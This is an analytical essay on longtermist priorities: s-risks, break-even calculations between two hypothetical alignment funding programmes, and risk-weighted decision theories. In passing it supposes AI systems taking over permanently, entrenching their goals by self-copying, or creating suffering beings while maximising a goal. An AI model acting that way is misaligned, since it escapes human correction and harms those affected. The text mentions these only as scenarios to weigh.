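One reason to believe Dichotomy is that any civilisation good enough to survive might keep improving until it was close to ideal. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is morally right and not care, or avoid learning it. A more careful version of the argument is that extra wealth soon stops adding much to personal comfort, so a rich enough person with even a weak wish to do good would spend nearly all further wealth on it. But people can have other wishes they could always spend more on, such as outranking everyone else, and they can be wrong about what is good. Those who want to do whatever turns out to be right might come to agree by pooling their evidence, but this would not change anyone who simply wants to build temples to a particular god.

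Dichotomy might also hold if there were a ceiling on how good a future can be. A hundred billion people living free, happy and peaceful lives sounds close to ideal. Few people would trade that for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better. If value levels off around that point, most civilisations that survive and do reasonably well will end up near the ceiling.

The trouble is that suffering does not seem to have a matching floor. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings in long lives of excruciating pain. A decision-maker can let this happen or take a gamble. The gamble will either end civilisation painlessly beforehand or make the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, which they find fairly plausible, the gamble is worth taking only when the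 chance of the painless end is above 90%. (The paper prints the condition as a chance below 0.1, which is the right threshold for the larger hell.)

Humanity's descendants could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If value has a ceiling but no floor, one happy planet could be almost as good as a future can get, while suffering would keep adding up across all of those systems. The worst future would then be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good, and a one in 10²² chance of it would be enough to make human survival bad in expectation. In the running example, the loss of 1,000 would become about 10²⁴, outweighing everything else in the table. MacAskill and Assadi argue from this that a ceiling on value cannot support Maxipok. They do not recommend extinction.

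The remaining defence of Dichotomy is that the best use of resources may be so much better than any other that a future not devoted to it is almost worthless by comparison. The evidence is thin and mixed. In one survey, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as the next most intense, but the perceived intensity of light and sound grows only logarithmically with the stimulus. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the claim but doubt that it would support Dichotomy even if true, because different groups might divide up space. Some might put their share to the best use while others wasted it, so the total value could be anywhere between zero and the best possible. If some groups created suffering, the total could be negative.

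If there were a vast number of groups, their differences might average out, and the priority would be for humanity to survive until the division. This argument works for many small, independent groups but not for a handful of large ones.

Maxipok could still be right without Dichotomy if only existential catastrophes had permanent effects. But MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century, where civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, is at least as likely as extinction. For example, an AI system enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly and check itself against stored backups, so its goals might never drift.

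Defenders of Maxipok reply that it is only a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it gives the wrong answer about an imaginary world government. They add that critics need to show that some other rule works better. A weaker form of Dichotomy may also be enough to support Maxipok. Most kinds of lock-in that rule out the best futures may leave less than a tenth of those futures' value, in which case they already count as existential catastrophes. Rival governments may also find it easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on the values that should shape it. These are decent reasons to keep using Maxipok when choosing between catastrophe and survival, but they don't help with choosing between catastrophes.

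Rejecting Dichotomy equally supports work on making good futures better, so it does not by itself favour Programme B either. MacAskill and Assadi recommend attention to "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their examples include the rights of digital beings and the governance of space. Suppose a Programme C improved the no-failure future by 5% of the difference between that future and extinction. The improvement would be worth 5 units with a probability of 70%, or 3.5 units in expectation, which is close to Programme B's 3.6.

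### Suffering risks

People who would rather work on the worst futures usually appeal to s-risks, or risks of astronomical suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, 2016) judges the scale of these risks against the expected future suffering that people can influence. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) instead compares them with all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. Under the 2016 definition, s-risks matter almost automatically to anyone trying to reduce future suffering, as long as they are likely enough and people can do something about them.

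Under either definition, an s-risk can be much less bad than extinction. Althaus and Gloor describe a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones. This is an s-risk, but there are ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one, and many people would prefer it to an empty universe. Sotala and Gloor therefore distinguish an "astronomical suffering outcome", in which a fraction of an enormous population suffers terribly, from a "net suffering outcome", in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time. In a "pan-generational net suffering outcome", miserable lives outnumber happy ones across all the people who will ever live. For someone who counts happiness and suffering equally, the suffering-heavy future in the running example is worse than extinction only if it is roughly of this last kind.

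Many people accept that some lives are worse than death. In a study of seriously ill hospital patients that Sotala and Gloor cite, a majority considered being unable to get out of bed or relying on a feeding tube worse than death. Sotala and Gloor argue that a whole civilisation could similarly suffer a fate worse than extinction.

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) groups s-risks by their causes. Incidental s-risks are by-products of people or AI systems pursuing other goals. Factory farming causes suffering in this way but is too small to qualify, because an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. Future cases might involve digital minds that feel pain while they work, or sentient characters in simulations run for research or entertainment.

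Good intentions might not prevent an incidental s-risk. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI system that tries to maximise happiness and accepts Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. Such a system might build robots that suffer if painless ones took longer to design. Leighton and Veldran argue more broadly in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026) that aligning AI with society's present values could make society's moral blind spots permanent.

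In an agential s-risk, someone causes the suffering on purpose, out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge, or to carry out a threat during a conflict. An AI system might also do so after a near miss in alignment. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent, as when wild animals suffer on a great many planets. Baumann considers these the least worrying, since nobody has found life beyond Earth. If humans spread wildlife to other planets, the risk would count as incidental instead. Baumann warns that the known examples may account for only a small fraction of s-risks.

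### The premises of the case for s-risk reduction

DiGiovanni identifies three premises for prioritizing s-risks. The first is longtermism, the view that altruists should focus on the long-term future because most of the beings they could affect will live then and because they can predictably do some good. The second is that reducing intense suffering should be among the top priorities. The third is that the best way to reduce it is to avoid the worst plausible outcomes.

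One objection to longtermism is that nobody can predict what today's actions will do over such long periods. DiGiovanni answers that some states of the world may last indefinitely once they begin. If one of these states is more prone to s-risks than another, people need only predict which one their actions make more likely, and that state may begin fairly soon. They still have to know which state is more prone to s-risks, which DiGiovanni concedes might be very hard.

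Focusing on worst cases makes sense only if a fairly small number of factors cause much of the expected suffering. If suffering had many unrelated causes, as mental illness may have, people would do better to address them separately. The focus also requires that the worst futures be far worse than typical ones. DiGiovanni expects this because no civilisation seems to have settled space on a large scale yet, so present suffering is probably small compared with what could exist. Future people may also eliminate familiar causes of suffering, such as disease and poverty, without help from the present generation.

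The remaining premise is moral, and several quite different views support it. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give reducing suffering much more importance than other goals. Negative utilitarianism gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, and in some versions no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. Other views are less demanding. According to the Asymmetry, creating a miserable life is bad, while creating a happy one is at best neutral. Prioritarians hold that helping someone matters more the worse off that person is.

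In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering* (2025), Simon Knutsson reaches a similar conclusion without relying on any general moral theory. Knutsson starts from the ethics of imposing risks on other people. It seems right to drive a little less carefully than usual to get an injured person to hospital, even though this puts pedestrians at slightly more risk. It seems wrong to do the same only to give an already comfortable passenger more pleasure. Knutsson calls this kind of gain a "pure benefit" because it doesn't reduce anything bad.

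Creating a vast, happy civilisation would be a pure benefit of this kind. The victims in a terrible future would probably not be the people who would be happy in a good one, and none of them can consent. Knutsson concludes that measures to prevent extinction should generally not increase the risk of large-scale severe suffering. Programme A fails this test because it raises the probability of the suffering-heavy future from 0.5% to 0.6%. Someone who thinks the happy lives in a good future matter greatly will find the test too strict, because it gives those lives no weight against even a small increase in risk.

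DiGiovanni also argues for reducing s-risks on the basis of moral uncertainty. People disagree about what makes a future good, but nearly all moral views count severe suffering as bad. Reducing s-risks might therefore be sensible even for someone whose preferred moral theory gives priority to something else. The argument is weaker than it looks, because people can agree that suffering is bad without agreeing that preventing it matters more than preventing extinction.

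Moral uncertainty can also favour preventing extinction, since survivors would have time to work out what matters. DiGiovanni replies that people may lose control of the future without dying out. AI systems could take over permanently, or space settlers could spread too far apart to coordinate. But if humanity survives and remains free to decide its future, it keeps the chance to discover that it was wrong about what matters.

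### Two objections: happiness and improbability

Classical utilitarians, who judge a future by its total happiness minus its total suffering, can reply that a flourishing future may be as good as a hellish one is bad, and far more likely. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument by Carl Shulman that supports this optimism. Some future civilisations may devote resources to producing as much pleasure per unit of energy as possible, and others to producing as much suffering. If pleasure and suffering can be produced equally efficiently, even a slight tendency towards benevolence would leave more happiness than suffering overall.

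Althaus and Gloor's answer depends on what they call a normative exchange rate, the amount of happiness needed to outweigh a given amount of suffering. Reducing extinction risk is good only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering is greater than that rate. Some prominent effective altruists told them privately that they expected a ratio of a million to one. Althaus and Gloor consider this far too confident, given factory farming and the likelihood of unforeseen developments. They still expect more happiness than suffering, so their estimate gives someone with an exchange rate of one to one no reason to prefer extinction to survival. They also argue that extra effort may achieve more on s-risks because so few people work on them.

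The other objection is that s-risks are too improbable to matter. Hardly anyone wants to create suffering for its own sake, and a technologically advanced civilisation should be able to give its members decent lives. Few beings would probably stay in conditions worse than death if they could end their own lives.

That last point doesn't apply to beings who have no way out, such as captives, animals, or digital workers without control over their own code. As for motives, Sotala and Gloor point out that people waste a third of all food while hundreds of millions go hungry, so the ability to prevent suffering does not guarantee that anyone will use it. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites factory farming as a smaller precedent for incidental s-risks.

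Althaus and Gloor also argue that many unlikely scenarios can add up to a substantial risk. For example, if ten independent scenarios each had a 0.05% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 0.5%, the figure in the running example. But real scenarios are not independent, because many of them require sentient digital minds, large-scale space settlement or both. If digital minds cannot suffer, many of the scenarios no longer apply. The precedents are better evidence that people will tolerate suffering than that it will reach an astronomical scale.

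### The break-even severity

How much severity is needed to make up for low probability is a question of arithmetic. Let S be the loss in the suffering-heavy future, and leave the other losses in the running example unchanged:

- Programme A: 0.100 × 10 + 0.055 × 100 + 0.006S = 6.5 + 0.006S
- Programme B: 0.200 × 10 + 0.099 × 100 + 0.001S = 11.9 + 0.001S

The expected losses are equal when 0.005S = 5.4, so the break-even loss is 1,080. Above that, Programme B has the lower expected loss, so preferring it doesn't require a risk-averse decision rule. Above 5,000, Programme A is worse than doing nothing, because its extra near misses cause more harm than the other failures it prevents would have.

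A loss of 1,080 is a stronger claim than it may seem, because the table measures losses from the no-failure future, which has a value of 100. Extinction loses that 100. At the break-even point, the suffering-heavy future loses the same 100 and a further 980, so its value is −980 and it is 9.8 times as bad as the no-failure future is good. A classical utilitarian who thinks the suffering-heavy future is only as bad as the no-failure future is good would set S at 200. Programme A then wins easily, by 7.7 to 12.1.

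The figure of 9.8 can come from moral views or from facts. A funder who weighs suffering and happiness equally would reach it only if the bad future contained 9.8 times as much suffering as the good one contains happiness. A funder who gives suffering ten times as much weight would reach it if the two amounts were roughly equal.

The break-even point also depends on the probabilities. In the table below, the probability of no failure changes as needed to keep the total at 100%.

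| Change to the example | Break-even loss S |
|---|---:|
| No change | 1,080 |
| A raises the suffering-heavy future to 0.7% instead of 0.6% | 900 |
| A leaves the suffering-heavy future at 0.5% | 1,350 |
| A lowers the suffering-heavy future to 0.3% | 2,700 |
| A reduces extinction only to 7.5% instead of 5.5% | 680 |
| B averts half of suffering-heavy futures instead of four-fifths | 1,500 |
| The suffering-heavy future is ten times as likely in every column | 180 |
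| The suffering-heavy future is a tenth as likely in every column | 10,080 |

If Programme A reduced the probability of the suffering-heavy future to 0.1%, as B does, A would be better than B however severe that future was. So the effect of alignment work on the worst futures matters a great deal, even if it is only a fraction of a percentage point.

The last two rows of the table follow a general rule. If q is the baseline probability of the suffering-heavy future, and both programmes change it in the same proportions as before, then:

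break-even S = 80 + 5/q

Someone who thinks the suffering-heavy future has a one-in-a-million chance would need it to be about 50,000 times as bad as extinction to justify prioritizing it. The objection that this future is too improbable to prioritize therefore works against people with a moderate view of how bad it would be, but not against those who think suffering adds up without limit across millions of star systems. Numerical forecasts of AI catastrophe could narrow the range of estimates for this future's probability, but not for its severity relative to extinction.

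The loss from extinction, E, also differs between some moral views. If a contained failure still has a loss of 10, Programme B is better when S is above 200 + 8.8E. Knutsson would count the deaths and suffering that extinction involves, but not the happy lives that never begin. If this reduced E to 20, the break-even value of S would be 376. Some negative utilitarians would count an empty universe as better than the no-failure future, because even a good future contains some suffering. E could then be negative, and preventing extinction would no longer count in Programme A's favour.

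A funder who is unsure which moral view is right might average them. Suppose the suffering-heavy future is as bad as extinction on one view and 200 times as bad on another. If extinction has a loss of 100 on both views, the funder should choose Programme B with as little as 5% confidence in the second view. But the difference between the best and worst outcomes could instead be the same on both views. If the suffering-heavy future has a loss of 1,000 on both, extinction has a loss of 1,000 on the first and only 5 on the second. The funder would then need to be 91% confident in the second view to choose B.

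Philosophers have not agreed on how to put different moral theories on a common scale, and MacAskill and Assadi warn that some methods give too much weight to whichever theory implies the highest stakes.

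## Whether bad outcomes should count for more than their probability

A funder who accepts every loss and probability in the running example can still prefer Programme B by giving bad outcomes extra weight. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, doesn't allow this, but the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that it can be rational and proposes an alternative theory, risk-weighted expected utility (REU).

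### Risk-weighted expected utility

Expected utility theory can justify some caution. A second million dollars usually improves a person's life less than the first, which is a good reason to prefer a safe million to an even chance of two million. But some common preferences don't fit the theory, no matter how people value extra money. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, gives the best-known example, from the economist Maurice Allais. People tend to prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also tend to prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The first choice maximises expected utility only if $5 million is less than 1.1 times as valuable as $1 million, and the second only if it is more than 1.1 times as valuable.

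Buchak's theory allows both choices. To score an option, list its outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ. Start from the worst, then add each improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The risk function r never falls as p rises, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, REU equals expected utility. If r(p) is smaller than p, the improvements get less weight, so the worst outcomes have more influence on the total. With r(p) = p², both of the Allais choices make sense if $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99 times as valuable as $1 million.

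In the running example, utility is the loss with a minus sign. With r(p) = p², the scores are:

- Baseline: −1,000 + 0.995² × 900 + 0.9² × 90 + 0.7² × 10 = −31.2
- Programme A: −1,000 + 0.994² × 900 + 0.939² × 90 + 0.839² × 10 = −24.4
- Programme B: −1,000 + 0.999² × 900 + 0.9² × 90 + 0.7² × 10 = −24.0

These figures equal the expected loss in the worse of two independent draws, with the sign reversed, so mild risk aversion is again enough to put B ahead. For rules of the form r(p) = pᵏ, B overtakes A when k reaches about 1.66. A person with that value of k would give up a 50% chance of 100 for a guaranteed 32.

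The margin is narrow because squaring the probabilities roughly doubles the weight of the suffering-heavy future but also nearly doubles the weight of extinction, which A makes rarer. The break-even loss for the suffering-heavy future drops only from 1,080 under expected loss to about 960. Buchak suggests that people can reasonably care at most about five times as much about the bottom half of outcomes as about the top half. This limit corresponds to r(0.5) = 1/6, or k = 2.58, and gives a break-even loss of about 900. A classical utilitarian who sets the loss at 200 would still choose A. Under this kind of rule, the choice depends far more on how bad the funder thinks the suffering-heavy future is than on how risk-averse the funder is.

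Expected shortfall (ES), the average loss in the worst cases, is REU with a more extreme risk function. At level α, r(p) is 0 for p up to α and (p − α)/(1 − α) for p above α. At the 99% level, r(0.995) is 0.5, while r(0.9) and r(0.7) are both 0. The baseline therefore scores −1,000 + 0.5 × 900 = −550, so its ES is 550.

ES over the worst 1% ignores contained failures because r is flat up to α. Pettigrew excludes rules with a flat stretch by requiring r to keep rising, but Mogensen requires only that r never fall. ES over the worst 1% is also far outside Buchak's limit because it gives no weight to the top half of outcomes. The tail would have to include at least 60% of cases to stay within the limit, and with a tail that large, Programme A scores better.

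### Pettigrew's case for hastening extinction

Pettigrew uses REU to challenge longtermists, with a model of four possible futures:

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

One unit of value is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure. Both long futures last a billion years, with about ten billion people alive at any time. A donor can give to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which peacefully and painlessly raises it by the same amount. The other three probabilities change in proportion.

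The Happy Future Fund adds about a billion units of expected value, and the Quiet End Foundation subtracts about a billion. With r(p) = p¹·⁵, the ranking reverses because the weight of the happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight of the miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million. The miserable future then has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely.

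Most of this reversal comes from discounting the happy future by a factor of 316, while the weight on misery rises by a factor of only 1.5. The argument therefore depends on the happy future being very improbable. If the happy future stays a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, the same risk function favours hastening extinction only when the happy future's probability is below about one in 10,000.

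The outlook in the running example is much better, with a 70% chance of no failure. Suppose a charity moved one percentage point of probability to extinction, taking it proportionally from the other outcomes. With r(p) = p², the score would fall from −31.2 to −32.8, so a funder who prefers Programme B for its lower risk would still oppose this charity. To support it, the funder would need a k of about 30, which is absurdly risk-averse. So a funder can accept REU, and even choose B because of it, without being committed to hastening extinction.

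Pettigrew found that the result held for any probability of extinction when k was at least 1.5. At k = 1.5, however, it fails if art, science and other achievements make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good as pleasure alone would make it. It also fails at k = 1.5 if both charities spend some of their money on improving the odds of a good future given survival and achieve a small improvement, though at k = 2 it holds even with a large one.

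Pettigrew extends the argument beyond risk-averse donors to everyone. In one example, the leader of eight hikers roped together on a dangerous climb can't consult the others, but knows that five would accept the risk and three would rather go down. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and infers that anyone whose choice might harm other people should blend those people's attitudes to risk, giving extra weight to the most cautious. Under Buchak's stricter rule, people should assume the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable, unless they know the affected person's actual attitude. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so under either rule even a donor who likes risk should be cautious about humanity's future.

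### Whose attitude to risk counts

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that donors need to adopt anybody else's attitude to risk. Buchak treats such an attitude as a person's own judgement about how to pursue their goals. Elected representatives and legal proxies may have reason to defer to these judgements, but it is less clear why a donor should. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the hiking case is more easily explained by a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. That duty would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without first learning how risk-averse the patient is.

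The rule is harder to apply to future people, because present choices affect who will exist and what attitudes to risk they will have. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone deciding when to have a child. A child born now would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up risk-averse. A different child, born later, would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk implies that the parent should have made the other choice.

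Judging each option by the attitudes to risk of the people it would create removes the contradiction, but it might, oddly, require a parent to raise a child in a slightly worse place just because children there grow up to enjoy risk.

Mogensen objects that respect for other people's attitudes gives no guidance when the population varies. To apply the idea to a group, Pettigrew combines everyone's risk functions into one and uses it to score total welfare. The alternative is to score each person's prospects with their own risk function and then combine the scores.

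The two methods can disagree even about two people who are certain to exist. Suppose both have the Allais preferences. One policy gives the first person a certain $1 million and the second person a 10% chance of $5 million. Another policy gives each of them the gamble they like less. Mogensen shows how to assign the lottery tickets so that both policies pay out the same prizes in every case, though not always to the same people. Total welfare is then always the same under both, so Pettigrew's method ranks the policies equally, although both people prefer the first. Mogensen concludes that respecting them means scoring each person separately.

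But that method works only if everyone has some level of welfare in every outcome. People who will exist only if humanity survives have no welfare level in a future where it doesn't, so their scores are undefined. Ignoring them would leave out nearly everyone in the far future. Another possible repair is to score each population that might exist and then apply REU to those scores. Mogensen shows how this can go wrong with an example in which adding a person with a life worth living lowers the total from 6.67 to 4.56. With the extra person, two outcomes have the same population, so the method discounts for risk twice, once within that population and again between populations.

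Pettigrew replied to an early draft of this objection in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023). He argues that donors must justify their risk function to the people they affect, but don't have to justify each choice they make with it. Those people care about their own welfare while the donor cares about the total, so they can disagree with the donor's choice even if they share the donor's risk function. Mogensen considers this defence weak in the lottery case, where the shared risk function gives the donor no reason to pick the policy that both people like less.

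Mogensen has the better of this exchange, I think it fair to conclude, only about donors who must answer to others.

A donor who is personally risk-averse can use REU without asking what anyone else would want, so the objections to blending people's attitudes to risk don't apply to that choice.

### Reducing the risks directly

Even for a very risk-averse donor, hastening extinction may be a poor way to avoid a miserable future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working directly on the possible causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever the donor's attitude to risk, a given reduction in the chance of a miserable future is better if it raises the chance of a good future than if it raises the chance of extinction. They also doubt that anyone could end humanity peacefully. More realistic means, such as a great-power war or a rush to build dangerous AI, could make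 a miserable future more likely.

The case for working directly on the risks applies to Programme B too. A programme that prevented any failure in the same four-fifths of suffering-heavy futures would reduce expected loss by 4, while B reduces it by 3.6. But B achieves nine-tenths of the benefit, so it is the better use of money if the other programme would cost over 11% more.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also show that REU can count against gaining a useful ability. Suppose civilisations on two planets will share the same fate, with a 70% chance of a utopia worth 100 on each planet and a 30% chance of a dystopia worth −100. With r(p) = p², this gamble scores −2 for a single planet, so extinction, at 0, is slightly better. Humans can end their own civilisation now, or wait for a 50% chance of developing the means to end the other one as well. Waiting does no harm and might spare the other planet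 a gamble that REU ranks below extinction, yet it scores −15.5, compared with −2 for extinction now. The possibility of ending both civilisations cuts the weight on utopia from 49% to 12.25%, but the weight on dystopia only from 51% to 27.75%.

This result is awkward for anyone who wants to use REU to plan for catastrophes. It doesn't apply to Programme B, which replaces only suffering-heavy futures, so no risk function can rank B below the baseline.

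### Whether risk aversion survives many choices

Thoma (2019) argues in *Risk aversion and the long run* that risk-weighted expected utility (REU) makes little practical difference. People make many risky choices over a lifetime, and their good and bad luck tends to even out. Someone who uses REU to plan the whole series will therefore choose roughly as an expected utility maximiser would.

In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson proves a version of this for any continuous risk function. If people repeat a choice between two options often enough, with independent results, REU favours the option with the higher expected value. A long enough series of other risky choices can have the same effect.

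A risk-averse rule can require an enormous number of repetitions before it favors a gamble with a higher expected value. Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101 people. With r(p) = p², the gamble scores about 0.01 and the certain cure scores 1. Wilkinson says the gambles score higher after 11 repetitions, but this is a mistake, because at that point they score about 1.1 and the certain cures score 11. The gambles need roughly 320,000 repetitions to score higher, because their expected value is only 1% greater. The correction strengthens Wilkinson's conclusion that risk aversion can still affect choices over a long series of decisions, especially rare decisions with very high stakes.

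Funding work to prevent AI catastrophes is very unlike taking a long series of independent gambles. A funder may make hundreds of grants, but they all affect the risk of the same few catastrophes. Extinction would end the series, and good luck with the other grants could not make up for it.

### Bad worlds and making no difference

Donors who call themselves risk-averse sometimes mean that they want to be confident their own money will achieve something. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from aversion to the world going badly. It defines the difference an action makes as how much better the outcome is than if the person had done nothing. A donor with difference-making risk aversion is cautious about that difference, however good or bad the world is overall.

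Greaves explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that such a donor should avoid work on preventing extinction, because one person's contribution has only a minuscule chance of changing whether humanity goes extinct early.

The running example shows how much the two attitudes can differ. We add a relief project that reduces the loss by 1 in every outcome, and assume that Programme A's extra near misses happen in cases that would otherwise have ended in extinction. The table shows each project's gain over doing nothing, with r(p) = p² in the last two columns.

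| | Expected gain | Averse to bad worlds | Averse to making no difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relief project | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Programme A | 4.0 | 6.8 | −1.5 |
| Programme B | 3.6 | 7.2 | 0.01 |

A donor who is averse to bad worlds should choose B, and a donor who is averse to making no difference should choose the relief project. The second donor places almost no value on B because it changes the outcome in only 0.4% of cases. This donor considers A worse than doing nothing because it has a 0.1% chance of turning extinction into a suffering-heavy future, and the donor gives that harm nearly twice its normal weight while heavily discounting A's benefits.

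Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence, the wish for the world to be better. This kind of risk aversion violates stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. Suppose the world will be worth 0 if a fair coin lands heads and 10 if tails, and an action would change these values to 11 and 0. The action improves an even chance of 10 to an even chance of 11. But the difference it makes is either +11 or −10, which scores −4.75 with r(p) = p², so the donor would refuse to act.

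The attitude also leads to bad results when many people share it. Suppose 10,000 donors can each save one person for certain or take an independent 1% chance of saving 200. With the same risk function, each donor chooses the certain rescue, and together they save 10,000 people. If they all gambled instead, they would save about 20,000, with almost no chance of saving fewer than 10,000.

Some of these problems may be fixable. *Better difference-making views* proposes versions of these views that, among other changes, no longer treat inaction as the default. Most of these versions could support risky longtermist work even more strongly than expected value does, so wanting to make a difference does not necessarily favour safe projects.

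The two attitudes also affect whether to split a budget. Greaves and colleagues think that donors who spread their money because they are risk-averse must be worrying about the difference they themselves make. Buchak argues in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* that avoiding risk can be a good reason to divide money between charities. It isn't a good reason in the running example, at least if half the money buys half of each programme's effect. Splitting the budget equally between A and B then scores −24.3 with r(p) = p², slightly worse than spending it all on B.

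### Duffy's comparison of causes

Laura Duffy's 2023 analysis for Rethink Priorities applied both attitudes, as well as aversion to uncertain probabilities, to estimates for several causes. To model aversion to bad worlds, Duffy used REU with eight states of the world, which cover every combination of whether hens are sentient and suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future.

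Duffy modelled difference-making in three ways. The first applies REU to the difference a project makes, and the second gives harms extra weight according to their size instead of their rank. Under both, an existential-risk project gets credit only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Under the third, a project gets credit for lowering the probability of catastrophe, with extra weight on pessimistic estimates of the reduction.

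The projects included malaria prevention, campaigns against cages for hens, shrimp welfare and two kinds of existential-risk work. The riskier kind had a larger expected effect but a lower chance of having any effect, and was less certain to help rather than harm. Rethink Priorities reports these results for existential-risk work:

- On expected value and on REU, it was between five and about a hundred times as cost-effective as the next-best projects if its effects lasted 10,000 to 100,000 years. If they lasted 100 to 1,000 years, it was about level with the hen campaigns.
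- When only preventing an actual catastrophe counted, even slight difference-making risk aversion made the riskier work worse than doing nothing. Moderate aversion did the same to the safer work.
- When lowering the probability counted, the safer work stayed cost-effective if it was likely to help and unlikely to backfire. The riskier work did much worse, and strong aversion to uncertain probabilities made it worse than doing nothing.

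Even mild difference-making risk aversion is enough to rule out all of this work. Duffy describes a donor who would give up saving ten people for certain only if the alternative had at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000. A donor maximizing expected value would require only a 1% chance. If only prevented catastrophes count, the risk-averse donor should fund none of the existential-risk projects. Under a power rule, this donor has a k of about 1.3, which is milder risk aversion than is needed to prefer Programme B to A.

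Campaigns to help hens did well under nearly every model, since hens are probably sentient and the campaigns have a good record. Insects are a harder case because they are numerous but may not be sentient. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* reports that one kind of risk aversion favours helping insects, while two other kinds favour helping chickens and people.

Rethink Priorities does not think the arguments for any one decision theory are decisive, and plans to compare its options under several. Comparing them this way is sensible for choosing between causes, but Duffy's model cannot help a funder choose between A and B. It treats an existential catastrophe as the loss of the future's value, so it does not separately represent futures worse than extinction.

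## Estimating the likelihood and size of rare disasters

The running example gives the suffering-heavy future a probability of 0.5%. If the true probability were ten times higher, Programme B would have a lower expected loss than Programme A. In research on rare events, even a good estimate can be off by a factor of ten.

### Why the tail is the hardest part to estimate

A thousand independent trials will contain about ten events from the worst 1%, but they have a 37% chance of containing none from the worst 0.1%. This matters little if the distribution is thin-tailed, because the missing events are not much worse than the ones in the sample. For example, for normally distributed losses with a mean of zero, expected shortfall (ES) over the worst 1% is only 1.15 times the 99% value at risk (VaR).

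With a heavy tail, the missing events can matter more than everything in the sample. The standard model is the Pareto distribution:

P(L > x) = (m/x)^a, for any x above the smallest loss m

The tail index a sets how fast large losses become rare. If a is 2, doubling the loss makes it four times less likely. If a is 1, doubling the loss only halves its probability. Solving for the loss at level α gives VaR(α) = m(1 − α)^(−1/a), and averaging VaR over all the levels above α gives:

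ES(α) = a/(a − 1) × VaR(α), if a is greater than 1

| Tail index a | ES divided by VaR | Share of expected loss from the worst 1% | Share from the worst one in a million |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 1.5 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 22% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 66% | 28% |
| 1 or less | undefined | undefined | undefined |

At a tail index of 1 or below, the average loss is infinite, so expected shortfall (ES) has no finite value. At 1.1, the average loss is finite, but more than a quarter of it comes from events with a probability below one in a million. A dataset of 100,000 observations probably contains no such event.

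The index is hard to estimate precisely. The usual estimator, which the statistician Bruce Hill proposed in 1975, uses only the k largest losses and has a standard error of about a/√k. With 100 losses from the tail and a true index of 1.1, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.88 to 1.32. ES is about four times VaR at the top of that range and infinite at the bottom. Ruling out an index of 1 would take roughly 465 tail losses.

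Averaging the observed losses is no better. For a tail index a between 1 and 2, the typical error of the sample average shrinks in proportion to n^(−(a−1)/a). When a is 1.1, this is n^(−1/11), so halving the error takes 2,048 times as much data.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that a heavy tail can arise from ignorance alone. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, which has thin tails, but people can estimate its spread only from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty about the spread turns the normal distribution into a Student's t distribution, whose tails shrink only as a power of the distance from the centre.

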